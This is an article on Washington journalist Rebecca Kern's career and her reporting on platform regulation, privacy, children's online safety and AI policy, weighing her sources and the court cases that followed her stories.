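# Rebecca Kern: career and reporting on technology policy in Washington

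## Career from American University to The Capitol Forum

Rebecca Kern is a journalist in Washington, D.C., and a senior correspondent for The Capitol Forum, a subscription news service for professionals who follow mergers, antitrust enforcement and regulation. She covers antitrust and competition policy in Congress. She previously spent several years at Bloomberg's policy news services, then reported on technology policy for Politico from November 2021 until at least February 2024. Between Politico and The Capitol Forum, she worked in public affairs at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and wrote freelance.

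Kern has covered health care, consumer product safety, energy and technology, and now covers antitrust. Nearly all the public information about the order of these jobs comes from short biographies published by employers and event hosts. Such biographies are usually based on text the subject supplies, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. They are good enough on who employed Kern but poor on dates.

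### Early work and the Bloomberg years

Kern has a bachelor's degree in journalism from American University in Washington. *Politico taps Kern for tech team* (Ahmed, 2021), a notice on the business-journalism site Talking Biz News, gives the longest list of her early jobs. She interned at USA Today and worked at U.S. News & World Report. She reported and edited for Pharma Intelligence, the drug-industry news arm of the publisher Informa, and freelanced for the health titles Modern Healthcare and MDedge. She also freelanced for The Washington Post Express, a free daily for commuters, writing about higher education and, in a section titled "Ready to Rent", apartment rentals. Those pieces date from before the Post closed Express in September 2019.

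Ahmed gave no years for any of this. Roush (2025), in *Capitol Forum hires Kern to cover antitrust*, credited Kern with more than 15 years as a policy and politics reporter before the move to The Capitol Forum. Counting back from November 2025 puts the start at about 2010 at the latest, and somewhat earlier if the total excludes Kern's time in government. The total presumably includes some of the trade-press work.

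At Bloomberg, Kern covered consumer product safety and energy, though Ahmed did not say which came first. She covered energy at Bloomberg Environment, where she rose from reporter to senior reporter. This was specialist journalism for subscribers, many of them lawyers, companies and officials who need to know what an agency is about to do. Her beat included the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate transmission of electricity and natural gas and which few general newspapers follow closely.

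Kern covered the commission under Presidents Obama and Trump, and the change of energy secretary from Ernest Moniz to Rick Perry, according to the National Press Foundation, a nonprofit that trains journalists and had her brief its fellows in November 2022. Moniz left office in January 2017 and Perry arrived that March, so she was on the energy beat by the start of 2017 at the latest. After Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, she reported from the island on the slow repair of the grid and whether renewable energy could supply more of the island's power.

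Kern next covered technology at Bloomberg Government, a news and data service for people who work with Congress and federal agencies. She reported on privacy, telecommunications, cybersecurity and the legal protection that shields technology companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Roush wrote in 2025 that Kern had covered technology policy "over the past five years", which suggests she changed beats around 2020.

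She also worked on Bloomberg Government's daily Tech and Cyber Briefing. She helped write the newsletter, according to Ahmed, or helped launch it, according to the National Press Foundation. Both may well be true, but the foundation's biography is the only source for her role in the launch, which is the larger claim.

Some of the Bloomberg articles also ran in Fortune, and three of them survive with dates on its author page, Fortune's *Rebecca Kern*. The byline, the line that names who wrote an article, is different on each:

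- On May 18, 2021, Kern and Andrew Pollack wrote up a New York Times report that a state-owned company held the data of Apple's Chinese customers.
- On August 25, 2021, Kern and Justin Sink reported on President Biden's call for chief executives to improve the country's cybersecurity after a wave of attacks.
- On October 26, 2021, Kern alone previewed a Senate hearing at which YouTube, TikTok and Snap planned to tell senators that they were nothing like Facebook.

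The first of these relays another newspaper's reporting, and a shared byline doesn't show who did what. The October piece is the closest to what Kern did next. It was published three weeks after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told senators that the company knew its products harmed some young users, and it covered what Congress might do about social media companies in general. Within four weeks of its publication, Kern had changed employers.

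### Politico, from November 2021

Ahmed reported on November 23, 2021, that Kern had joined Politico's technology team to cover "online speech, misinformation, content moderation" and broader technology policy on Capitol Hill. The National Press Foundation described the beat in almost the same terms a year later. Neither description mentions artificial intelligence. Telecommunications and cybersecurity, a large part of Kern's Bloomberg job, were no longer listed among the main subjects, although broader technology policy could include all three.

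Platforms moderate content when they decide to remove, label, demote or keep a user's post. Most of this is routine, such as deleting spam. The political fight is over the rest. Broadly, Republicans have accused the large platforms of suppressing conservative views, while Democrats have accused them of leaving up too much false or dangerous content.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, is the law at issue in that fight. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, which stops most lawsuits over that material, and it separately protects a service that takes material down in good faith. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, among other exceptions. Kern's biographies refer to this law when they list "tech firms' liability shield" among her subjects.

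Politico has a free website for general readers and also sells Politico Pro, a subscription service for people who follow policy professionally. Typical customers are lobbyists, trade associations, companies' government-affairs offices, and staff in Congress and the agencies. Subscribers get reference tools as well as articles. In early 2024, a Pro newsletter linked legislators' names to a directory of Congress, bill numbers to a legislation tracker, and hearings to an events calendar. Each issue ended with the names of two account managers subscribers could contact.

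Morning Tech is a weekday newsletter on technology policy, with one lead author and contributions from colleagues. For example, the issue of February 7, 2024, *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November* (Culhane, 2024), was written "with help from Brendan Bordelon and Rebecca Kern". It opened with a longer item on state bills against deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Shorter items on lobbying, antitrust and Congress followed, then job changes and the day's events. Kern was one of twelve people on the team list at the bottom.

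The credit in the February 7 issue shows that Kern contributed but not what she contributed, because the newsletter's items have no individual bylines. One item fits her beat. It reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had asked the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill allowing victims of online child sexual exploitation to sue the platforms that hosted the material. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the Democrat who co-wrote Section 230, blocked the request and argued that the bill would weaken encryption. Kern, Culhane or Bordelon may have written the item. *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation* (Culhane, 2024), published the day before, credited three other reporters with helping and named Kern only in the team list.

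Both issues of Morning Tech are public because they are on the website of Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. Each included an item about his work on AI, and someone saved each one the morning after it came out. The people Morning Tech covers are often subscribers too, and they have reasons to want a mention.

They also supply some of the news. For the February 7 issue, the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, gave the newsletter the first look at its letter to the White House about subsidies for chipmakers. Two senators did the same with a letter urging the Federal Communications Commission to outlaw robocalls that use cloned voices. This gives the sender prominent placement before the right audience and gives Politico an exclusive. An "exclusive" in this kind of journalism can therefore be anything from a letter provided by its author to a document that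 officials would have preferred to withhold. That range matters in judging Kern's reputation for scoops. An earlier version of The Capitol Forum's *Rebecca Kern* credits her with breaking news on children's online safety bills and with obtaining the text of the Biden administration's AI executive order.

Morning Tech continued after Kern left Politico. Katherine Long became the newsletter's new anchor in October 2025, according to *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2025).

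### The Federal Trade Commission and freelance work

The date Kern left Politico is unknown. She was on the team list on February 7, 2024. Her next job was at the FTC under Lina Khan, whose time as chair ended in January 2025, so Kern moved during the roughly eleven months between those dates. The move probably came in the first half of that period, for a reason related to TikTok.

Kern was a public affairs officer at the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. According to The Capitol Forum's *Rebecca Kern*, she "oversaw communications on major tech enforcement cases", including the children's privacy suit against TikTok. Public affairs officers typically prepare announcements and handle questions from reporters, as Kern herself had been at Politico. The Justice Department filed the TikTok suit on August 2, 2024, according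 to Westwood Minute's *FTC Investigation Leads DOJ to Sue TikTok and Parent Company ByteDance*. If Kern handled the announcement, she was at the FTC by then. This is likely but not certain, because she could have joined later and dealt with the case as it went on.

The suit is based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires an online service to notify parents and get their consent before it collects personal information from children under 13. TikTok was already under a 2019 order that settled earlier allegations of the same kind. The FTC's announcement of the complaint alleged that TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, had knowingly let millions of younger children use a platform meant for people 13 and over, and had kept collecting their data. Human reviewers allegedly spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child.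 Children could also bypass the age check by signing in with a Google or Instagram account, and TikTok labeled these accounts, which eventually numbered in the millions, as "age unknown".

The government also alleged in its complaint that TikTok gathered more data than it needed in its separate mode for children, and shared some of it with Facebook and another firm to win back children who had been using the app less. Parents who asked TikTok to delete a child's account allegedly met a series of obstacles, including a second form that repeated the first. The government asked for a permanent injunction and civil penalties, which by law could reach $51,744 per violation per day. Kern, who had covered children's safety and privacy as a reporter, now spoke for one of the parties.

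Tech Policy Press' *Rebecca Kern*, a contributor page at an online publication on technology and democracy, describes her time at the FTC as "a short stint" and introduces her as a freelance writer on technology policy in Washington. The page has no date and lists no articles. The freelance period must fall after the FTC job and before November 2025, so it could have lasted anywhere from a few months to more than a year.

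### The Capitol Forum

Roush announced on November 18, 2025, that The Capitol Forum had hired Kern as a senior correspondent covering antitrust. By mid-2026, the publication described her beat as "antitrust and competition issues on Capitol Hill". *Rebecca Kern*, a speaker-style biography from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), describes her as The Capitol Forum's first Capitol Hill reporter on technology policy. These descriptions are compatible because the largest technology companies are also among the main targets of antitrust enforcement, so a reporter who covers Congress on one subject will regularly encounter the other. Still, the emphasis has shifted from platforms' rules on speech to their market power.

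Kern reports on a field in which her former employer, the FTC, is one of the two federal enforcers. The Capitol Forum discloses her FTC job and presents it as a qualification.

Her work there is hard for outsiders to see because most of what The Capitol Forum publishes is for subscribers. The free samples in its *Editor's Picks* from September 2026 show some of its range. One article reported that the European Commission was preparing a second fine against Apple under the EU's digital markets rules. A weekly column on the antitrust agencies covered topics including the written answers that Adam Candeub, the nominee to lead the Justice Department's antitrust division, had given to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Such confirmations are part of Kern's beat, but the samples are listed without authors, and no 2026 article under her byline is publicly available to compare with her Politico work.

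## Reporting on online speech and platform regulation, 2021 to 2022

By mid-2022, Congress had not agreed on rules for how social media companies moderate content, and state legislatures were trying to write their own. In *Push to rein in social media sweeps the states*, a Politico article from that summer, Kern reported that legislators in 34 states had introduced more than 100 content moderation bills over the previous year. Three had become law, in Florida, Texas and New York, and federal courts had blocked the Florida and Texas laws from taking effect.

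### How the survey worked

The counts came from Politico's analysis of data from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers of both parties and tracks bills in all fifty legislatures. Kern did not explain how Politico decided which bills were about users' posts, or how it handled bills that fit two categories.

The time window is also too loose to treat three in a hundred as a success rate. Florida's law dates from more than a year before the article, the senator behind New York's law introduced it in 2021, and many of the 2022 bills were still pending.

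Kern sorted the bills into four categories: banning censorship, reporting hateful content, regulating addictive algorithms and mandating transparency. She gave a count only for the first, more than two dozen. She didn't break down the remaining bills, roughly three-quarters of the total, so a reader can't tell whether there were many transparency bills, for example, or only a few.

Another count gives some support to this picture. BSA, a trade group for software companies, found 193 platform regulation bills in 36 states in 2022. The number of states is nearly the same, and BSA's broader definition, which included matters such as debt collection, would explain the higher total. BSA also found that about 60 percent of the bills and resolutions on online content never got a public hearing. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and many of the bills in such counts have no real prospect of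 passing.

The full copy of the article on the New York Senate's website contains three errors. It dates Florida's law to March 2021, but Governor Ron DeSantis signed it in May, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Moody* (2021). One passage calls New York's law "the new Texas law". The copy also labels James Gallagher, a California assemblyman who led the Assembly's Republicans, as a Democrat. The "Texas" error was probably in Politico's own version, because it also appears in *Push to rein in social media sweeps the states*, an extract posted by NetChoice, a technology lobbying group, on its site. None of the errors changes the totals. The party label matters most because Kern was using Gallagher's bill to illustrate what Democrats wanted.

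### Banning censorship

Republicans wrote most of the bills in the first category, after the major platforms removed Donald Trump following the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. That September, Texas passed HB 20, which forbids platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from moderating content based on viewpoint. The statute does not define "viewpoint," as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2021) noted. Florida's SB 7072 bars platforms from removing political candidates, with daily fines for violations.

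The argument against these laws rests on the First Amendment, which restrains governments, not companies. Under this argument, a platform is speaking when it chooses which posts to publish, so a state that orders it to carry a post is compelling speech. Scott Wilkens, a lawyer at the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, told Kern that the two laws were "pretty clear violations" of the platforms' rights. Jeff Kosseff, who taught cybersecurity law at the U.S. Naval Academy, agreed on the principle and also warned that states could impose fifty conflicting sets of rules on the internet.

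Supporters reply that the speech worth protecting is the users', and that a few large companies should not control what people see. Kern gave this argument one sentence and did not attribute it to anyone. Of the eight people she quoted in the article, three were legislators, and the only Republican among them was talking about a children's safety bill. The lack of a named source for the supporters' argument is a real gap in a survey whose first category was a Republican project, especially since both states had already defended their laws in court.

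Kern was better at explaining what the Texas and Florida laws would do in practice. In June 2022, Facebook took down an ad in which Eric Greitens, a Republican Senate candidate in Missouri, called for the "hunting" of "Republicans In Name Only". Twitter labeled the same ad abusive but left it visible. Kern wrote that Facebook's decision could have exposed it to lawsuits if the laws had been in force.

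Both laws reached the Supreme Court, which in July 2024 set aside the appeals court rulings and sent the cases back. NetChoice and a second industry group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had brought facial challenges, which ask courts to strike down provisions entirely, not just in particular uses. To win, the groups must show that the unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the constitutional ones, according to *States in the Vanguard*, Just Security's later overview of state laws. The lower courts had focused on news feeds. The justices wanted to know whether the Texas law would also cover services such as Etsy, Uber or Gmail, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported.

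On the central question, however, the Supreme Court took a position close to that of Wilkens and Kosseff. It reasoned that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to decide what a feed contains, and that the First Amendment protects those choices.

Florida has since argued that algorithms pick posts to keep each user watching, so there is no editor whose speech needs protection. Judge Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected this argument in the *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) because people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. The judge also found that platforms could not obey one provision as written. It bars them from using algorithms to place posts by or about candidates ahead of or below other posts, but every post in a feed is ahead of or below another.

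Even so, Hinkle declined to strike the law down without a trial, because the two sides still disputed how widely it applies. *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that he would hear the case without a jury that September. Meanwhile, the parties had kept to most of the original injunction. The Texas case also went back to a trial court, where NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) extended the industry groups' challenge to part of a newer state law.

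### Reporting hateful content

New York was the only state that had enacted a law in the second category. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S. 4511 in early June 2022, in a package of bills that followed a mass shooting in Buffalo. By Kern's account, the law required social media networks to give people an accessible way to report hate speech and to respond directly to anyone who did. Companies that failed to comply could be fined up to $1,000 a day.

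Anna Kaplan, the Democratic state senator who introduced the bill, told Kern that the state was not telling companies "what policy to put in" but was only giving users a way to report. Chris Marchese, NetChoice's counsel, objected that the statute's definition of "hateful conduct" was broad enough to cover speech the Constitution protects. They disagreed about whether a company had to adopt the state's definition or could keep its own.

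The lawsuit that followed centered on the same point. Law professor Eugene Volokh and the video site Rumble challenged the law. According to Reason's *New York's Online Hate Speech Law Raises Serious First Amendment Concerns*, Volokh would have needed a hateful conduct policy for the comment section of a legal blog, which is much smaller than the giant platforms in Kern's article. The law took effect in December 2022, and a federal judge blocked it two months later.

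In 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit set out two possible readings of the law. If the law lets companies publish their own moderation policy and offer a general complaints channel, it is a disclosure rule, which courts review leniently. If it requires companies to build the state's definition of hateful conduct into their policies, it is unconstitutional. All three judges considered the second reading the most natural, according to *Volokh v. James*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE. Two of them still asked New York's highest court what the statute meant.

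That court chose the lenient reading in June 2026. It also decided that a network need not respond to a user's report (Freeman, 2026, *Plaintiff Social Media Platforms Brought Suit in Federal Court*). Kern had described a duty to respond, so her summary now looks wrong, though the law's wording was unclear enough that federal judges had to ask about it. Kaplan's description looks more accurate. Mann and Polster (2026), in *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct*, expected the ruling to save the law, but that is for the Second Circuit to decide.

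### Addictive algorithms

The third category had support in both parties. Several bills followed Frances Haugen's disclosures about Instagram's effects on young girls. The most ambitious one Kern described, AB 2408, passed the California Assembly in late May 2022 but never passed the state Senate. It would have made platforms liable for knowingly harming users under 18 through their products, and would have let children who became addicted, or their parents, sue. Successful class actions would have brought at least $1,000 per person.

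Kern laid out the argument most fully here. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jordan Cunningham, said that it did not "touch or regulate content at all", since companies could still allow any posts they liked. Dylan Hoffman, a lobbyist for the trade group TechNet, replied that a feed holds people's attention because of its content, so penalizing companies for holding attention penalizes them for showing good content. Kosseff also thought that restricting how speech is distributed restricts the speech.

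Wilkens took a position between them, telling Kern that a bill can "implicate the First Amendment" without violating it and that a court might uphold this one because the state has a strong interest in protecting young girls. Under standard constitutional law, a court that finds a law affects speech still has to ask how directly it does so and whether the state has a good enough reason.

Courts have since given this position some support. In October 2026 an appeals court allowed Florida to enforce a separate law that bans social media accounts for children under 14. According to The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law that targets social* (2026), the court said the law implicates the First Amendment but is probably content-neutral. Judge Hinkle had also suggested that courts might uphold regulation of a platform that mainly feeds users whatever keeps them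 engaged, even if the same regulation would fail elsewhere. A ban on accounts is different from a right to sue over addiction, so neither opinion settles whether AB 2408 would have survived.

The article covers algorithms at length but does not cover artificial intelligence as a subject of legislation. Children's safety was one of its four categories, and Kern later covered the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a federal bill.

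### Transparency

Transparency bills would make platforms report on their moderation decisions. Kern listed four states with such bills that year, Mississippi, Tennessee, New York and California, but described only a federal proposal in any detail. Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, had drafted a bill to make companies disclose some of their data and explain how their algorithms amplify content. Coons told Kern that the bill would not solve the problem but might show what the problem was.

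Wilkens thought that disclosure rules of this kind "may very well be constitutional". A company that must publish its rules can still choose them. Just Security explained that the industry objects mainly to the burden, because a platform that has to justify every removal may remove less, and the state will then have indirectly influenced its editorial choices.

Kern reported that the 11th Circuit, a federal appeals court, had upheld the disclosure requirements in Florida's law in May 2022, but the court let only some of them stand. According to the summary in Judge Hinkle's order, it left in place the duties to publish standards, give notice of changes and disclose view counts, but found the duty to explain individual moderation decisions probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court later set aside the whole decision. The 11th Circuit's distinction is still useful, because the industry has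 a much stronger objection to justifying each decision than to giving a general account of a platform's rules.

States have since had some success with general disclosure requirements. In August 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company X against another New York law, which requires platforms to disclose how they monitor hate speech and disinformation, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech* (2026).

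### Techdirt's response

Within the month, Gizmodo's *Dozens of states are jumping on the social media censorship bandwagon* (2022) repeated Kern's count of 34 states. Techdirt, a technology policy blog that opposes most regulation of online speech, responded at greater length.

Techdirt's *More Than Two Thirds Of States Are Pushing Highly Controversial* credited Kern with "an amazing job cataloging" the bills and recommended reading her whole article. The blog criticized the bills and considered nearly all of them unconstitutional. It compared their number to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with more requests than it can handle, because the small groups that defend online speech could not answer every bill in every state.

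Techdirt also criticized Wilkens, calling it "beyond disappointing" that the Knight Institute, which it respected, would say a law on algorithms might be constitutional. It quoted the remarks about AB 2408 but left out that Wilkens had called the Texas and Florida laws, the two best known in the article, clear violations.

Techdirt's praise is useful but limited evidence. The specialist outlet followed these bills closely and was willing to criticize press coverage of them; the same post complained that many in the media were cheering the bills on. But Techdirt did not check Kern's count, and a long list of bad bills suited its argument.

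### The federal privacy bill

Kern's survey omits data protection, a large area of state lawmaking. Just Security later grouped state social media laws under content moderation, child safety and data protection. Kern covered data protection mainly as a story about Congress.

In June 2022, party leaders in Congress released a draft of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would set a national standard for what data companies may collect about people and how they may use it. Kern's report on the draft, excerpted in Dissent's *Bipartisan draft bill breaks stalemate on federal data privacy negotiations* (2022), opened with decades of failure in Congress and then suggested that lawmakers were "finally close to making it happen". The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 on July 20, the first time a congressional committee had sent a comprehensive privacy bill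 toward a floor vote, according to Brookings' *Federal privacy negotiators should accept victory gracefully* (2022).

By November the bill had stalled. On November 30, Kern was one of six speakers who briefed journalists in a National Press Foundation fellowship on data privacy. The foundation's summary of the session, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) Didn't Pass* (2022), quotes her on why the bill stalled. Republicans wanted the federal law to override state laws so that companies would face one standard, while Democrats wanted individuals to be able to sue over privacy violations, which Kern said was "not something they've been willing to give up on". Republicans had accepted a right to sue with a two-year delay, but the bill still lacked the support of Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee.

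Kern was mostly explaining other people's positions as a reporter, but she went a little further on enforcement. The bill relied on state attorneys general and the FTC, and she told the fellows that the FTC, her later employer, "has been continually underfunded". She also pointed out that the United States was one of the few developed countries without a federal privacy law, and that many American companies already complied with the European Union's privacy law.

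## Reporting on AI and children's online safety, 2023 to 2024

The federal privacy bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023. By autumn, Congress had not passed rules for artificial intelligence either, and President Biden was preparing an executive order. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have, so it needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. Politico obtained a draft and reported on it in late October 2023, shortly before Biden signed the order on October 30. That report is the only AI story mentioned in The Capitol Forum's biography of Kern.

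### The draft executive order

The draft's main requirement was that companies developing the most powerful AI models report to the federal government on how they trained and tested them. A Bloomberg article, also published in the South China Morning Post as *Biden to sign executive order requiring companies building powerful AI models*, presented this requirement as a use of the government's buying power, since agencies are large customers of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

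The signed order had a firmer legal basis. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over private industry for national defense, to make developers share safety-test results, according to Semafor's *Biden to sign sweeping artificial intelligence order*. The act can reach developers that sell nothing to the government, whereas a condition on government purchases affects only companies that want the government's business. The order did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

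Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023) reported that the draft would consider models "malicious" above a certain amount of computing power until the Commerce Department set technical criteria. That summary is misleading if the draft matched the signed order, which treats such models as having capabilities that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

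Most of the draft covered how agencies should handle AI in their own fields. The Labor Department would have to publish guidance for contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the housing department would have to do the same for tenant-screening software. The draft only "encouraged" two financial regulators, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to check for bias in lending, probably because presidents have traditionally avoided directly ordering independent regulators to act. It also proposed easier immigration for AI experts. This Week Health's *Sweeping new Biden order aims to alter the AI landscape*, a short summary of Politico's story, also lists health, education, copyright, competition and a new AI council.

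Kern's share of the work on the Politico story is harder to establish. The Capitol Forum, her current employer, credits her in a promotional biography with "obtaining exclusive text" of the order. At Politico, an editor credited more than a dozen reporters, while a colleague credited Mohar Chatterjee and Kern. Both Politico accounts could be right if Chatterjee and Kern led the story and other reporters read the parts of the draft, which was more than 100 pages long, that covered their own subjects. Kern clearly had a prominent part, but the claim that she alone obtained the text rests on the Capitol Forum biography.

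"Exclusive" is also too strong, because Bloomberg Government had a 111-page draft dated October 23 and Axios had one with the same date. Politico may have published first or had a better copy. Since several newsrooms had a draft that week, it was probably circulating fairly widely, though it's unclear whether officials wanted it to. Getting it early was still useful to Politico's paying subscribers. Axios published its story on a Friday and the White House released the order the following Monday, so a lobbyist with a good account of the draft had a weekend's head start.

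President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) records.

### Morning Tech on February 7, 2024

Three months after the signing, Politico's technology newsletter covered a letter about the order from Senators John Hickenlooper and Mike Braun to the acting labor secretary. Mallory Culhane wrote the issue with help from Kern and Brendan Bordelon. The order had told the Labor Department to assess how well agencies could help workers whose jobs AI disrupted. The senators asked how far the department had got and whether Congress needed to update any laws.

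Four of the issue's six main items were about AI. The unsigned items are evidence of what Kern's team was covering that week, but not of what she wrote herself.

The longest item was about deepfakes in elections. As of February 5, legislators in 27 states had introduced 39 bills that year on AI in campaign messages, 21 of them in the roughly two weeks since a robocall with an AI imitation of Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to skip the state's primary. The timing suggests the robocall prompted some of the bills, but many legislatures begin their sessions in January, so part of the increase would probably have come anyway.

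The item linked to a bill tracker kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and quoted one of its organizers, Ilana Beller, on why states should pass such laws. Using an advocate's count is fine if it is accurate, but the item did not mention that Public Citizen was also campaigning for the bills.

The article was more useful on how the bills differed. Many would only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought this inadequate and compared it to a bank warning customers that it might defraud them. He preferred Minnesota's 2023 law, which applies in the 90 days before a vote and prohibits deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent and with intent to "hurt a candidate or influence the result of an election". A bill in Arizona covered the same period, and one in New York covered 60 days.

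West has a point, since a false recording is still false when it carries a label. But a ban restricts political speech directly, and courts usually judge such restrictions much more strictly than disclosure rules. The First Amendment objection appeared throughout Kern's 2022 survey of state content moderation bills. The deepfake item omits it, and the only critics included thought the bills were too weak.

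Congress also had a bipartisan bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would have banned deepfakes of federal candidates but not of candidates in state and local races. Beller thought a national law would be better for consistency but did not expect one before the November election. The item also reported a belief, which proved correct, that Congress would pass no major AI legislation that year.

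The next item covered a post by David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of public policy, in which he urged Congress to regulate AI and "avoid a patchwork of state regulations". Zapolsky counted hundreds of AI bills in the states that year, which is consistent with the figure of 39 because that figure covered only campaign messages.

The item set Amazon's call for regulation, which could look like a concession, against the history of lobbying over privacy. After California passed the first state privacy law in 2018, technology companies lobbied Congress for a milder federal law that would override it. When that failed, they adapted to the state laws and sometimes helped shape them. Amazon's post looked like an early attempt to avoid a repeat with AI. The item predicted that lobbying for a federal bill would grow if states began to pass AI laws. Kern had explained the same disagreement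 over federal and state power, as it applied to privacy, to National Press Foundation fellows in 2022, but that doesn't show that she wrote the item.

The issue has a few signs of how quickly these newsletters are put together. One sentence gives the date of an Indiana vote twice. Another item reports that competition advocacy groups applauded "the agency's investigation" into large companies' investments in AI startups, but doesn't name the agency, which was the FTC.

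### The STOP CSAM Act and the January hearing

The item closest to Kern's beat was about the STOP CSAM (child sexual abuse material) Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin that would let victims sue platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved it and four other children's safety bills the previous spring, but none had reached a vote of the full Senate. On February 6, Hawley tried to get a vote by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ron Wyden objected.

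Hawley argued that victims should be able to sue the platforms, as they can sue companies in other industries, and that until they could, "this will not change". He called the platforms' protection under Section 230 a "sweetheart deal" that Congress had given to the most powerful companies in the world.

Wyden objected that the bill would weaken encryption, and called doing so "the single biggest gift" Congress could give to people who want to stalk and spy on children. Wyden did not defend the companies' treatment of victims. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company cannot check it for abuse material. If the law makes hosting such material expensive, the company has a reason to stop offering encryption. Children would then lose the encryption that keeps strangers from seeing their messages and photographs.

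The disagreement is about whether Congress can write the bill's liability rules so that a company does not risk a lawsuit just for encrypting messages. According to Culhane, Judiciary Committee staff were already revising the bill to address this, which suggests that its supporters took the objection seriously. The item presented both senators' arguments, though it said Wyden had "echoed talking points" from technology, civil liberties and privacy groups and used no such phrase for Hawley. Hawley and Durbin reintroduced the bill in 2025.

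Hawley was trying to use the attention from a hearing the week before. On January 31, the Judiciary Committee had questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Shou Chew of TikTok, Linda Yaccarino of X, Evan Spiegel of Snap and Jason Citron of Discord. The hearing was titled "Big Tech and the Online Child Sexual Exploitation Crisis" (Hendrix, Iyer and Miller, *Transcript*, 2024). Senators pressed the executives to say which bills they would support, and Yaccarino backed the STOP CSAM Act. Zuckerberg apologized to families in the room.

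Politico published at least two stories on the hearing that day. *Press coverage of Senate hearing featuring ParentsSOS* (2024), a list of articles connected with a group of bereaved parents, includes both. One is headlined with a senator's remark to the companies, "Collectively, your platforms really suck at policing themselves". The other is titled "The real reason Congress isn't regulating social media: It's complicated". Kern is an obvious candidate to have written either, given her beat, but the list names the parents who took part in the coverage, not the reporters.

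Politico was pessimistic about what the hearing would achieve. Semafor's *Lawmakers grill Big Tech CEOs over online child safety* quoted Politico's report that there was "very little room in an election-year schedule" for floor votes. A week later, an aide to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer told Politico that Schumer was still waiting for the bills' sponsors to find more support.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

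The Senate passed one of the bills, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), by 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, as part of a package with an update to the children's privacy law. The House never voted on it, so Politico's forecast was wrong about the Senate but right about the prospects for a new law that year.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, after Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook and Instagram. They reintroduced it in May 2023, and it became the most prominent children's safety bill during Kern's time at Politico. The Capitol Forum credits her with "breaking news on kids' online safety legislation in Congress" but does not name a bill or an article. Some of that news was probably about KOSA.

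The core of the Senate bill is a duty of care. In negligence law, a person who owes someone a duty of care must take reasonable steps to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. KOSA would apply this duty to platforms used by minors. According to Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, a company would have to take care "in the creation and implementation of any design feature" to prevent and reduce a list of harms. The list has included eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying and sexual exploitation.

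Under a duty of care, a regulator could ask, for example, whether a company had considered how autoplay, which starts a new video when the last one ends, affects a 13-year-old late at night, and whether it had taken reasonable steps in response. The bill would also give minors the strictest privacy settings by default and let them turn off algorithmic recommendations.

Supporters say this regulates products, not speech. Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reply that a feed affects people through what it shows, much the same argument that Kern reported in 2022 over California's bill on addictive algorithms. A company worried about liability for eating disorders might hide every post on the subject from teenagers, including posts by people who have recovered.

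Much of the concern was about who would decide what counted as harmful. Early versions let state attorneys general enforce the duty of care, and LGBTQ groups feared that some of them would use it against material about gender and sexuality. Senator Blackburn added to these fears in a video that appeared in September 2023, in which she promoted KOSA while talking about protecting children from "the transgender" in American culture. In February 2024 the sponsors changed the bill so that only the FTC could enforce the duty of care, while states could enforce other parts. That answered part of the objection, but it depended on the FTC being reasonably independent of the president. Kern had probably gone to work for the FTC by the time the Senate passed KOSA.

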